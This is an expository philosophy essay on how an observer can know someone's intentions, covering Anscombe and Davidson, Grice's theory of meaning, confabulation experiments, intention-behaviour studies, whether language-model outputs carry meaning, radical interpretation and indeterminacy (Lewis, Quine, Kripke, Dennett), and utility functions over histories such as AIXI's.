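Davidson's carbon copier is the main objection to Anscombe's claim. A man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He neither knows nor is confident that the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson thought that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. In Davidson's second example, a man writes a will to provide for his children, but may doubt until he dies that it will work.

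According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, defenders of Anscombe reply that it matters whether the man making the copies can fix any that fail. If he can check the sheets and write over the faint ones, he knows that he is in the process of making ten copies even though he might never finish, just as someone can know that she is crossing a road although a car might hit her halfway. If he has only one attempt, getting ten legible copies would depend a lot on luck, and it is doubtful that he would be making all ten intentionally.

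John Schwenkler gives an example that is harder to answer. A man is filling one of several cisterns in order to poison a household, and he knows that some of them are broken but not which. The one he is filling is sound. He controls what he is doing and has a reason for filling the cistern, so he seems to be filling it intentionally. But he can say only that he thinks he is filling it.

In *Knowing Achievements*, Stathopoulos defends Anscombe by setting out the argument behind Davidson's examples. The argument concerns what Stathopoulos calls achievements, such as making ten copies or winning a race. Its first premise is that to know you are doing one of these things, you must know that you will succeed. Its second is that you can do them intentionally without knowing that you will succeed. It follows that you can do something intentionally without knowing that you are doing it. Stathopoulos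 thinks either premise can be rejected. Perhaps, strictly speaking, nobody achieves anything intentionally, and a runner only runs intentionally and ends up having won. Or perhaps anyone who intentionally makes ten copies does know that ten copies will result. But people naturally describe athletes as winning intentionally, which counts against the first reply. Against the second, Davidson's copier seems to be making ten copies intentionally even though he lacks confidence in the result.

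An observer who wants to know someone's intentions doesn't need Anscombe's full claim to be true. Even Davidson accepted that agents know what they are doing under at least one description. The copier doubts whether the carbon paper is working, but he can still report correctly that he is trying to make ten copies.

The source of such knowledge is less clear. The philosopher Paul Grice complained that if deciding to do something includes believing that you will do it, then decision is "licensed wishful thinking", because you form the belief without enough evidence. He held that people work out what they are going to do from what they have decided and what they know about their abilities. Sarah Paul defends a similar view and thinks the inference is usually too quick and automatic for people to notice. Peter Carruthers suggests that people understand their own actions using the same processes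 they use to understand other people's, but with far more information. If he is right, the man at the pump could misread himself in some of the ways the neighbour could misread him.

### How a hearer works out what someone means

The neighbour also has to understand the man's answer. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two ways in which things mean something. If spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and it makes no sense to add that he hasn't. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted and there are seats left. Grice explained this second kind of meaning by the intentions of whoever makes the sound, mark or gesture. Roughly, a speaker means that something is so if she intends:

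1. her hearer to believe that it is so;
2. her hearer to recognise that she intends this;
3. her hearer to believe it at least partly because of that recognition.

The first clause is not enough. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to believe that the other man is guilty, but the handkerchief doesn't mean that he is. The murderer hopes the detective won't notice his intention, so the second clause excludes this case. The third clause excludes the case of Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that intention. But the head would convince her whatever Herod intended, so he has shown her that John is dead without telling her.

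Suppose the labourer is resting with his back to the gate when a workmate catches his eye and coughs loudly. The cough sounds false and the workmate looked at him first, so the labourer can infer that the workmate is probably trying to tell him something. The workmate can see the gate, and the only thing there that would matter to either of them is the foreman. So the workmate wants the labourer to believe that the foreman is coming, and wants him to recognise that intention. The workmate has no reason to trick him, so the foreman probably is coming, and the labourer starts pumping again.

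The labourer interprets the cough by inverse planning, helped by knowing his workmate and the yard. A hearer who also had to work out the speaker's whole language would face the problem Davidson called radical interpretation.

In *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964), Peter Strawson found a kind of case that meets all three clauses even though nobody tells anybody anything. In Stephen Schiffer's later version, a man wants his friend to believe that a house has rats. He knows she is secretly watching him, but she doesn't know that he knows. He lets a rat loose in the house, expecting her to realise that he is trying to make her believe it has rats, and to conclude that he wouldn't do this unless it really had them. He intends her to form the belief, to recognise that intention and to rely on recognising it. But he is pretending that nobody can see him, so he isn't telling her anything.

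A fourth clause would exclude this case by requiring him to intend that she recognise his second intention too. But a more elaborate deception could get around that clause, and any further clause could be evaded in the same way. Grice later proposed a general rule instead, that the speaker must not intend to mislead the hearer about how he means to produce the belief.

An ordinary lie does satisfy Grice's analysis. If the plotter tells the neighbour that he is only there for his wages, he intends her to believe it, and to believe it partly because she recognises that intention. She can understand what he means and still be wrong about what he is doing.

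### When words and actions don't match

Suppose a woman tells a friend on Friday that she is going to give up smoking on Monday, and on Monday the friend sees her with a cigarette. She may have lied, knowing she had no intention of giving up. Or she may have deceived herself. She had just bought two cartons and made no plans for managing without them, but she ignored what this suggested because she badly wanted to think of herself as someone about to quit.

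She misreported her intention in both of these cases. But she may instead have meant what she said and changed her mind over the weekend. Or she may still intend to quit, and have lit the cigarette out of habit before she noticed. This last case would be a mistake in performance, like buying margarine.

Confabulation is a false explanation that a person gives without meaning to deceive anyone, usually because they don't know the real one. If the friend asks why she is smoking, she may blame a difficult meeting when she lit up because a colleague had left an open packet beside her. Unlike someone who deceives herself, she needn't want the explanation to be true. She can confabulate about Monday's cigarette and still have been right about her intention on Friday.

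The risk of lying also affects how much the neighbour can learn from the man at the pump. After seeing him work on one unpaid holiday, she put the probability that he was a poisoner at about 0.16. Suppose he now tells her that he is only there for the money. If 90% of wage earners and 80% of poisoners would say this, the probability falls only to about 0.15. If 5% of poisoners would confess, and only one wage earner in ten thousand would claim to be a poisoner, a confession would instead raise the probability to about 0.99. Wage earners would rarely confess, just as they would rarely pump on an unpaid holiday.

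### Explanations people make up

In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a snow scene to the right half and a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech. He picked out a picture of a shovel with his left hand, which the right half controlled. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

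Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling more than we can know* (1977) that people without brain damage do something similar. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to prefer those further to the right. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% chose each pair. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, almost all said it had not.

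In another study that Nisbett and Wilson described, students assessed a job applicant from a file. The researchers varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. For most of their judgements, the students were poor at reporting which details had influenced them. Other people, who only imagined assessing her, gave nearly the same answers about what would influence them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, and have little or no direct access to the process behind it.

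Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that this test was unfair because the effect of position shows up only when researchers compare many shoppers, and each shopper saw the stockings in only one arrangement. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) pointed out that shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, they were right to deny that they chose by position, although their rule favoured the last pair.

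Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by secretly swapping what people had chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, they showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had not chosen.

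Participants noticed about 13% of the switches at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to at most about 26%. Many participants then explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had really chosen wasn't wearing any. The explanations for switched faces were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices.

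Some participants may have noticed a switch and been too polite to mention it. The choices also mattered little, and people might be much better at noticing a switch when more is at stake. In later work, Johansson and colleagues found that participants tended to prefer the face they had originally rejected when they saw the pair again. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the original choice and still fit the person's later choices.

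The people in these experiments generally knew what they were doing but went wrong when explaining why. Shoppers knew they were choosing stockings, and participants pointed at the face they meant to point at. Such errors matter more on Davidson's causal account than on Anscombe's, because on Davidson's a person who is wrong about what caused her action can also be wrong about the intention with which she acted. On either account, the neighbour should trust what the man says he is doing now more than his explanation of why he did something last month.

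### How often people do what they say

Psychologists have measured how well people's stated intentions predict what they do. They typically ask people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I intend to exercise three times next week", and later find out whether they exercised. Paschal Sheeran's *Intention-behavior relations* (2002) combined the results of ten meta-analyses, covering 422 studies and about 82,000 people. The average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, so differences in stated intention accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour.

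Sheeran also looked at which people accounted for the gap between intention and behaviour, using studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of people who intended to act did not, whereas only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so. So for behaviour of this kind, "I won't" is a much better guide than "I will". This is partly because it takes effort to go for a run and none to stay at home.

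Correlations can overstate how much intentions influence behaviour. Someone who already runs every week will probably intend to run and then run, perhaps mostly from habit. Many studies also relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, which they may have adjusted to match their stated intentions.

In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Thomas Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore collected 47 experimental tests in which a treatment changed one group's intentions compared with another's. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, a change of 0.36 means a random member of the treated group would do more of the behaviour than a random member of the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. Some of the effect on behaviour may not have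 come from intentions, since a treatment that persuades people to exercise could also teach them how. Intentions had less influence where people had less control over the behaviour or where habits could easily form.

An observer who only wants to predict what someone will do can use the correlation whatever its cause. But some of the 47% who didn't act on their stated intention will have had it and then changed their minds, forgotten or fallen ill. The questionnaires also measure intention crudely, because someone who ticks "agree" may only want to exercise, or expect to, without having decided to. These studies therefore measure whether people follow through better than they measure whether people know their own intentions.

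### Whether fluent text shows any intention

The speakers discussed so far have all been people, who certainly have intentions even when they misreport them. Language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text, can also produce statements of intention such as "I'm going to check that for you". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that Descartes treated the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied situations as the one reliable outward sign of thought. Until recently, machines could not do this well enough to seriously challenge his test. Freire and colleagues suggest that people now see minds in fluent text somewhat as they see faces in clouds, even when they know that a computer produced it. They add that some attributions of mental states to such systems may be correct.

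Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable communicative intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is really a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so the meaning of her word seems to depend on what she intended and not on the most sensible interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning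 in themselves and could belong to any number of languages. Something about the speaker has to settle which conventions she is using, such as whether "boot" means footwear or part of a car. She need not be able to put her intentions into words, so children can mean things too.

They support the second premise by describing how models work. A model breaks text into pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. The tokens often don't match meaningful units of language, and "bat" gets the same numbers whether it means an animal or sports equipment. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so they argue that if it has any implicit intention at all, it is to predict the next token. Sita answers a question about trains by recalling facts about trains, but a model has only statistics about which tokens tend to occur together.

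This is the weaker premise. The numbers for "bat" are the same only when they first enter the model. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, later layers change these numbers based on the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up with different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Developers also reward models for whole answers and completed tasks, in addition to training them to predict tokens. These facts don't show that a model intends to refer to the animal, but they do mean that identical initial numbers can't rule it out.

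Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask a narrower question, which is whether a model's words pick out things in the world. Their reasoning is:

1. A word refers to a thing if its user belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the word traces back to that thing. The user needs no experience of the thing and no accurate beliefs about it.
2. Language models may belong to such a community.
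3. Therefore their words may refer.

The first premise comes from a philosophical tradition called externalism. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. The name he uses refers to Peano because of its history. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they wouldn't be saying anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the objection that models receive only strings of symbols, since those strings also have histories that connect them to things.

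They are more tentative about the second premise. They take the fact that models interact in linguistically ordinary ways as some evidence that models belong to the linguistic community, but don't claim that this settles the matter. They also accept that reference may require a minimal intention to use a word as one's community does, and they leave open whether models can have such an intention.

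Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that this intention helps determine what a speaker refers to. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's observation that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. A general intention to follow one's community also wouldn't settle which kind of bat someone meant. They think readers give a model's outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. This pretence is often worthwhile, since a reader who takes "a bat is a mammal" to be about the animal can learn something true.

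Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, the model may not have the intentions its text describes. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A sentence such as "I'm going to delete the file" could therefore be about a particular file when the model has no intention of deleting it.

Such sentences can still be useful as evidence even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is right. Spots can mean measles in Grice's first sense although nobody intends anything by them. Similarly, if a system that outputs "I'm going to delete the file" usually goes on to delete it, the sentence is a sign of what will happen next. Researchers can check how reliable that sign is by changing the system's situation and seeing whether its actions still match its words.

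## Interpreting words and actions together

The neighbour could weigh the man's answer because she understood it. Suppose instead that he is a foreigner whose language nobody nearby speaks. She would then face Davidson's problem of radical interpretation, which is to work out what he means, believes and wants without already knowing any of the three.

### The circle

She can't infer the man's desires from his pumping unless she knows his beliefs. He may want the household to have a drink if he believes the water is clean, or want them dead if he believes it is poisoned.

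She could learn his beliefs from what he says, but only if she knew what his words meant. Suppose he says "ulo" whenever it rains. She can conclude that "ulo" means "it is raining" only if she assumes that he believes it is raining at those times. If he thought the drops were coming from a broken gutter, the word might mean "the gutter is leaking". So she also needs to know his beliefs to work out what his words mean.

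Grice explained meaning by the speaker's intentions. Davidson (2004) argues in *Problems of Rationality* that an observer can't start interpreting a stranger's words this way. Intentions arise from beliefs and desires, and the observer can't identify the detailed intentions behind the words until she understands what the words mean.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already solved a smaller version of this puzzle in the 1920s. A person's choice between bets depends on two unknowns, how likely he thinks each outcome is and how much he wants it. Suppose a man would rather win a horse than a hat, but doesn't mind whether he gets the horse on heads and the hat on tails or the reverse. He must think heads and tails equally likely. Once an observer has found an outcome to which the man gives a probability of a half, she can use it to measure how much he values other prizes, and then use those values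 to measure his other probabilities. But the man has to understand the bets, so an observer who can't yet speak to him can't use this method.

### From preferences to meanings

Davidson's solution starts from one kind of evidence, a person's preference for one sentence to be true rather than another. The neighbour might discover that the man would rather "ulo" were true than "keth" without knowing what either means. His preference depends on what the sentences mean to him, how likely he thinks various outcomes are, and how much he wants them. Davidson proposes that a large enough pattern of such preferences could reveal all three.

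It isn't obvious how an interpreter would find out which sentences a speaker prefers true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, ask how an observer could tell whether someone picks a sentence because he wants it to be true or because he already believes it. Davidson accepted that preferring a sentence true is a psychological attitude, and claimed only that an observer could detect it before she could interpret anything.

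Her first step is to find the man's words for "not", "and" and "or". For this, Davidson used a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the things that have probabilities and utilities are propositions, the claims that sentences express. Davidson replaced the propositions with uninterpreted sentences. If s and t can't both be true, the utility of "s or t" is an average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

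U(s or t) = [P(s) × U(s) + P(t) × U(t)] / [P(s) + P(t)]

Jeffrey gave a utility of 0 to any tautology, meaning a sentence that is true whatever happens, such as "it is raining or it is not". Since either s or its negation must be true, their weighted average also has to be 0:

P(s) × U(s) + P(not s) × U(not s) = 0

So a sentence and its negation can't both be better than a tautology, or both worse, which gives the neighbour a pattern to look for. Logicians write "not both" as "|", so "s | s" means "not s", and they can define "and" and "or" using this connective alone. If one of the man's words means "not both", he won't rank both s and "s | s" above a tautology. She can build the tautology itself from the same word, as "t | (t | t)".

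Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* describes two failed attempts that preceded Davidson's test. One looked for sentences meaning "either A or B but not both", on the assumption that such a sentence always ranks between A and B. The logician Stig Kanger showed Davidson that it needn't. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 2 and 3. Let A be "the first or the second", with a utility of 1, and B be "the first or the third", with a utility of 1.5. "A or B but not both" then means "the second or the third", which has a utility of 2.5 and so ranks above both A and B.

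Rabinowicz found gaps in the final test as well. Davidson's conditions also fit "neither … nor", because that reading turns the supposed tautology into a contradiction, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't rank contradictions. An extra condition rules out that reading, but the word might still mean something like "it is improbable that both". Rabinowicz thinks the neighbour could handle this by guessing a meaning and checking whether the man's other preferences make sense under it.

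The second step is to obtain his degrees of belief and desire. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and utilities that fit them. Rearranging the last equation gives the probability of a sentence in terms of two utilities:

P(s) = 1 / (1 − U(s) / U(not s))

If being paid today has a utility of 2 for the man and not being paid has a utility of −3, he gives being paid a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 0.6. The neighbour can also compare the man's probabilities without any numbers. If the man likes two sentences equally, and better than a tautology, he thinks the one whose negation he likes less is more likely.

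She assigns meanings only in the third step. She looks for events that change the probability he gives to a sentence. If "ulo" becomes nearly certain for him whenever rain starts, she can tentatively suppose that "ulo" is true if and only if it is raining. She also looks at which sentences he treats as evidence for others. If he considers "ulo" more probable given a sentence that seems to be about a patter on the roof, that supports her reading.

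The neighbour has to apply the principle of charity, which means assuming that the man is mostly right about what is in front of him and that his beliefs are broadly consistent. These assumptions allow her to separate a mistake from a difference in meaning. Without them, she could translate "ulo" as "it is sunny" and suppose that he is wrong about the weather every day.

An interpreter can still find that a speaker makes mistakes. In Davidson's example, a learner says "That's a cow" in front of a bull. The learner may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or may use "cow" for both. No single sentence could settle which, but the interpreter has a further clue if the learner also says "That's an udder" about cows and not about bulls.

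The sentences would also help the neighbour with her original question. The plotter and the labourer both pump, but the plotter would rather "The chiefs die and I go unpaid" were true than "The chiefs live and I get paid". The labourer would probably rank these the other way round. The method is less helpful if the labourer both wants his wages and loathes the chiefs. It could show that he has both desires and how strong each one is, but not which caused him to pump. On Davidson's account of acting for a reason, the labourer's intention depends on which desire caused the action.

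### What the preferences leave open

In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete and coherent set of preferences doesn't determine unique probabilities and utilities. The table describes the man's attitude to being paid today in two ways.

| Description | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Paid | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| First | Not paid | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |
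| Second | Paid | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Second | Not paid | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |

In the first description, he thinks he will probably be paid and would be fairly pleased. In the second, he thinks he probably won't be paid, but would be more pleased if he were. Probability times utility is the same in both, and so is his ranking of every sentence. The second description comes from multiplying each sentence's probability in the first by 1 − U/6, where U is the sentence's utility, and dividing the utility by the same amount. This works as long as every utility in the first description is below 6.

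Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that the problem would go away if the man's utilities had no limits, so that he could always think of something better. But people probably don't have preferences like this, and it would be strange if someone needed them to have beliefs at all. They argue that other versions of decision theory either set requirements that ordinary people can't meet or rely on evidence that a radical interpreter couldn't collect.

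This could be mere underdetermination. There may be a fact about whether the man expects to be paid that his preferences don't reveal, and he might show it by looking surprised when the foreman leaves without paying. The underdetermination affects intentions indirectly, because a foreseen side effect is by definition one the agent expects. Both descriptions give him the same aims and choices, but they differ on what he expects. If the outcome were the death of the household, they could differ on whether he thought it likely.

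Rabinowicz also objects that no language has enough sentences for Bolker's theorem. The theorem requires that every consistent claim can be made more detailed and remain consistent. It also requires that for any set of claims, even an infinite one, there is a single claim exactly as strong as all of them together. A language can't meet both requirements. The second would require a single sentence that settles, for each of an infinite list of simple, unrelated sentences, whether it is true or false. Nobody could make that sentence more detailed without contradicting it, so the first requirement would fail. Davidson might need only an approximate result, but Rabinowicz says proving one would not be trivial.

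### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked a more general question. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside him and what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing yet about his mind. Lewis wasn't interested in how anyone could do this in practice. He wanted to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. His answer was that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies six constraints, which he took from common sense:

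1. Karl believes and wants roughly what we would, given his evidence and upbringing (charity).
2. His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he moves (rationalisation).
3. He tries to speak truly and expects others to do the same (truthfulness).
4. A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences (generativity).
5. He is normally disposed to say what he believes (manifestation).
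6. His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours (the triangle principle).

Lewis's principle of charity allows for understandable mistakes. If someone has always told Karl that a poisoned well is clean, an interpreter should expect him to believe it. Lewis also preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as just one part of his behaviour, and then work out what his words mean. He thought Davidson's earlier method, which started with the sentences a person holds true, put too much weight on language. On Lewis's approach, a man who never spoke could still have fairly definite aims.

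Charity of this kind might decide between the two descriptions in the table. If the foreman has paid the man on nine days out of ten, the man ought to expect his wages, which favours the first description. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the interpreter would need to know what the man took his evidence to be and how he reasoned from it, which is part of what she is trying to find out. They conclude that Lewis must also rely mostly on decision theory in the early stages of interpretation, so he faces the same problem.

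In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that interpreters should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's whole kind. He compared Karl with a faulty pocket calculator. A certain state of its circuits counts as storing a particular number because that is what the state does in other calculators of the same model, even if it does something else in this one. Similarly, a man could be in a state that counts as intending to go home, even if some defect keeps that state from ever getting him moving. An observer with records of this man alone might then miss his intention.

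### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Some philosophers argue that even if an observer knew everything a person would ever do or say, the meanings of some of the person's words would remain unsettled, and there would be nothing further to discover that could settle them. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and nobody can point to a rabbit without also pointing to part of one.

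The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. A yes suggests that "gavagai" means the whole animal only if the linguist has correctly translated the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would also say yes if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Quine thought that a translator could always save an unusual translation by changing how other words are translated. He concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other.

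Quine intended this as a claim of indeterminacy. He accepted that observations also underdetermine theories in physics, but thought translation had an extra problem, since even all the truths of physics wouldn't settle which translation manual was right. McGinn notes in *Indeterminacy* that the argument depends on there being a fact about whether a rabbit is the same thing as one of its parts. The argument is supposed to show that there is no fact about which of them the word means.

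The rabbit example alone supports only the claim that behaviour underdetermines translation. To conclude that translation is indeterminate, Quine also had to assume that only dispositions to public behaviour could make one translation correct. A critic who thinks that the causes of someone's words also help determine their meaning can reject that assumption.

The example also makes little difference to intentions. A hunter who says he is going to trap a gavagai will succeed in the same circumstances on either translation, since he can't trap a rabbit without trapping its undetached parts. Lewis accepted that the meanings of whole sentences don't determine the meanings of their parts. He also accepted that when no interpretation satisfies all six constraints, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he didn't believe that two interpretations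 could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ on what someone believes, what they desire or what their whole sentences mean. If anyone proved this possible, he would conclude that philosophers hadn't yet found all the constraints.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument that he had found in Wittgenstein's work. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that in the past you used "+" for a different function, which Kripke called quus:

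- if x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y;
- otherwise, x quus y = 5.

On this suggestion, 68 quus 57 is 5, so you should have answered 5 to keep using "+" as you had before. All your earlier answers fit both functions. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. You might reply that you learned a method, such as counting out two heaps of stones and then counting them together. But the sceptic can say that by "count" you meant something that also changes when a heap has 57 stones or more.

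Kripke gave three objections to the reply that you meant addition because you were disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked. First, your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you heard the end of them, so you aren't disposed to give any sum for them. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, his dispositions fit a function on which his wrong answers are correct, but he still means addition and gets it wrong. Appealing to what he would say with unlimited memory and no errors doesn't solve this, because we have to know which function he means before we can say what counts as an error. Third, what you meant is supposed to settle what you *ought* to say, whereas a disposition is only about what you will say.

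If Kripke's argument works, it shows indeterminacy, because the sceptic lets you search your whole mental and physical history and claims that nothing in it makes "plus" the correct account of what you meant by "+". The argument is directly about intentions, since the sceptic asks what you intended by "+", and it applies to any intention that covers cases the agent has never considered. For example, the labourer intends to pump whenever the cistern is low, but everything he has done so far also fits an intention to do so until he has filled it 10,000 times and then to let it run dry.

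But the argument, if it works, threatens both descriptions equally, so it gives the neighbour no special reason to doubt that she can tell a labourer from a plotter. The two men also differ in ordinary dispositions, such as what each would do if he learned that the poison had lost its strength. Kripke's point about impossibly long numbers doesn't apply to these dispositions, but his point about mistakes still does, because a plotter might keep pumping out of confusion.

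Kripke also set out a solution that he attributed to Wittgenstein. On this view, no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that he means addition by "plus", but other people are entitled to say that he does if his answers agree with theirs often enough. Davidson objected that a difference between a learner's answers and a teacher's doesn't show whether the learner is misusing the teacher's concept or correctly using another one.

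Lewis replied in a different way in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He thought some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really are alike. Cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of "quadding" are not. Nothing in an ordinary person amounts to an intention to do something different once the numbers reach 57, so she intends to add. In effect, naturalness is a further constraint on interpretation, of the sort Lewis had said philosophers would have to look for.

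This reply works only if there are objective facts about naturalness, which many philosophers doubt. A sceptic may also ask why such facts should affect what a person means. People sometimes intend unnatural things, such as charging a different fare to anyone over 65. Lewis can allow for this, since a conductor who follows that rule will have learned it or will act on it. But naturalness doesn't help us choose between hypotheses that are about equally natural, as "he is pumping for his wages" and "he is pumping to kill them" seem to be.

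### Two equally good interpretations

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour that let observers predict it, though imperfectly. Two observers could therefore find different patterns in the same behaviour and disagree about which parts were noise. Suppose a man pumps water for a family. One neighbour thinks he does it for money, and another thinks he wants the family to have enough water. Over 100 days, each neighbour predicts his behaviour correctly on 90, but they are wrong on different days. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact that made one of them right.

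So far this is only underdetermination, and the neighbours could look for a day when the man is paid but the cistern is full. Dennett claims that the tie might remain after every such test. The man's aim would then be indeterminate, if Dennett is right that having a belief or desire consists in showing a pattern of this kind. Someone who thinks that intentions are inner causes can reply that one of the two aims may still be what moves the man's arm. Of the three arguments, this one bears most directly on the neighbour's question, because the rival interpretations can give the man different aims in a single action.

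It is hard to say how often such ties would happen. Dennett thought them very improbable, according to a summary quoted on the blog New Savanna (2018). Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test for whether a system really has a pattern, based on whether a short computer program could interpret the system as having it. This test might break a tie if one interpretation needed many more special rules than the other, but two short programs could still do equally well.

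### Whether rival schemes are like temperature scales

Davidson thought that indeterminacy of interpretation was no more troubling than being able to weigh things in either grams or ounces. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, he later made the same comparison with temperature. The same day can be 20 °C and 68 °F without contradiction, because a simple formula converts one number into the other. Both scales also rank days from coldest to hottest in the same order. If rival interpretations are related in this way, an observer who chooses one over another isn't making a mistake.

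The comparison with temperature scales works for some of an interpreter's choices. For example, she can double all of a man's utilities without saying anything different about him. It works less well for the two descriptions of his attitude to being paid. A formula converts one into the other, and they predict the same choices, but they differ on whether he thinks he is more likely to be paid or not to be paid. Two temperature scales never differ on which day is hotter. Davidson could reply that only the combination of belief and desire is real, and that a probability on its own is like a number without a unit. But this is hard to accept, because a man waiting for his wages either expects them or doesn't.

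Dennett's rival neighbours are even less like two thermometers with different units, since no formula converts "he wants the money" into "he wants the family to have water", or the plotter's intention into the labourer's. If nothing about a man at the pump settled which of the two he was, the difference between convicting him of intending to kill and acquitting him would still be more than a choice of units.

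## Utility functions over histories and why they fit any behaviour

Suppose the neighbour has worked out what the man at the pump intends and wants to represent it with a utility function. A function that scores only results would miss part of the intention. A man who intends to earn his wages has a different aim from one who would just as happily steal the money, though both may end the week with the same amount. A history includes how each man got his money, so a utility function over histories can score the two weeks differently. But these functions are so flexible that, whatever an agent does, at least one of them fits.

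### Scoring a whole history

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a standard definition. Time passes in steps. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and then receives an observation *o*, each from a finite set. After *t* steps, the history is:

h = a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … aₜ oₜ

The labourer's history might begin "pump, foreman watching, pump, foreman gone, rest". Hibbard's utility function assigns every finite history a number between 0 and 1. Other theorists score only complete histories, which may be infinite. A partial history is then the part that has happened so far.

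The environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. An environment and a policy together determine the probability of each history, which is needed to calculate the policy's expected utility.

Much of this framework comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who described AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and acts to maximize its expected total reward. Rewards are numbers it receives along with its observations.

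In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced AIXI's total reward with a utility function over histories. They proved that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the score. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose a man's history scores 1 − 1/n if he first rests on day n, and 0 if he never rests. He can always score higher by waiting another day, but he scores 0 if he waits for ever, so no policy is best.

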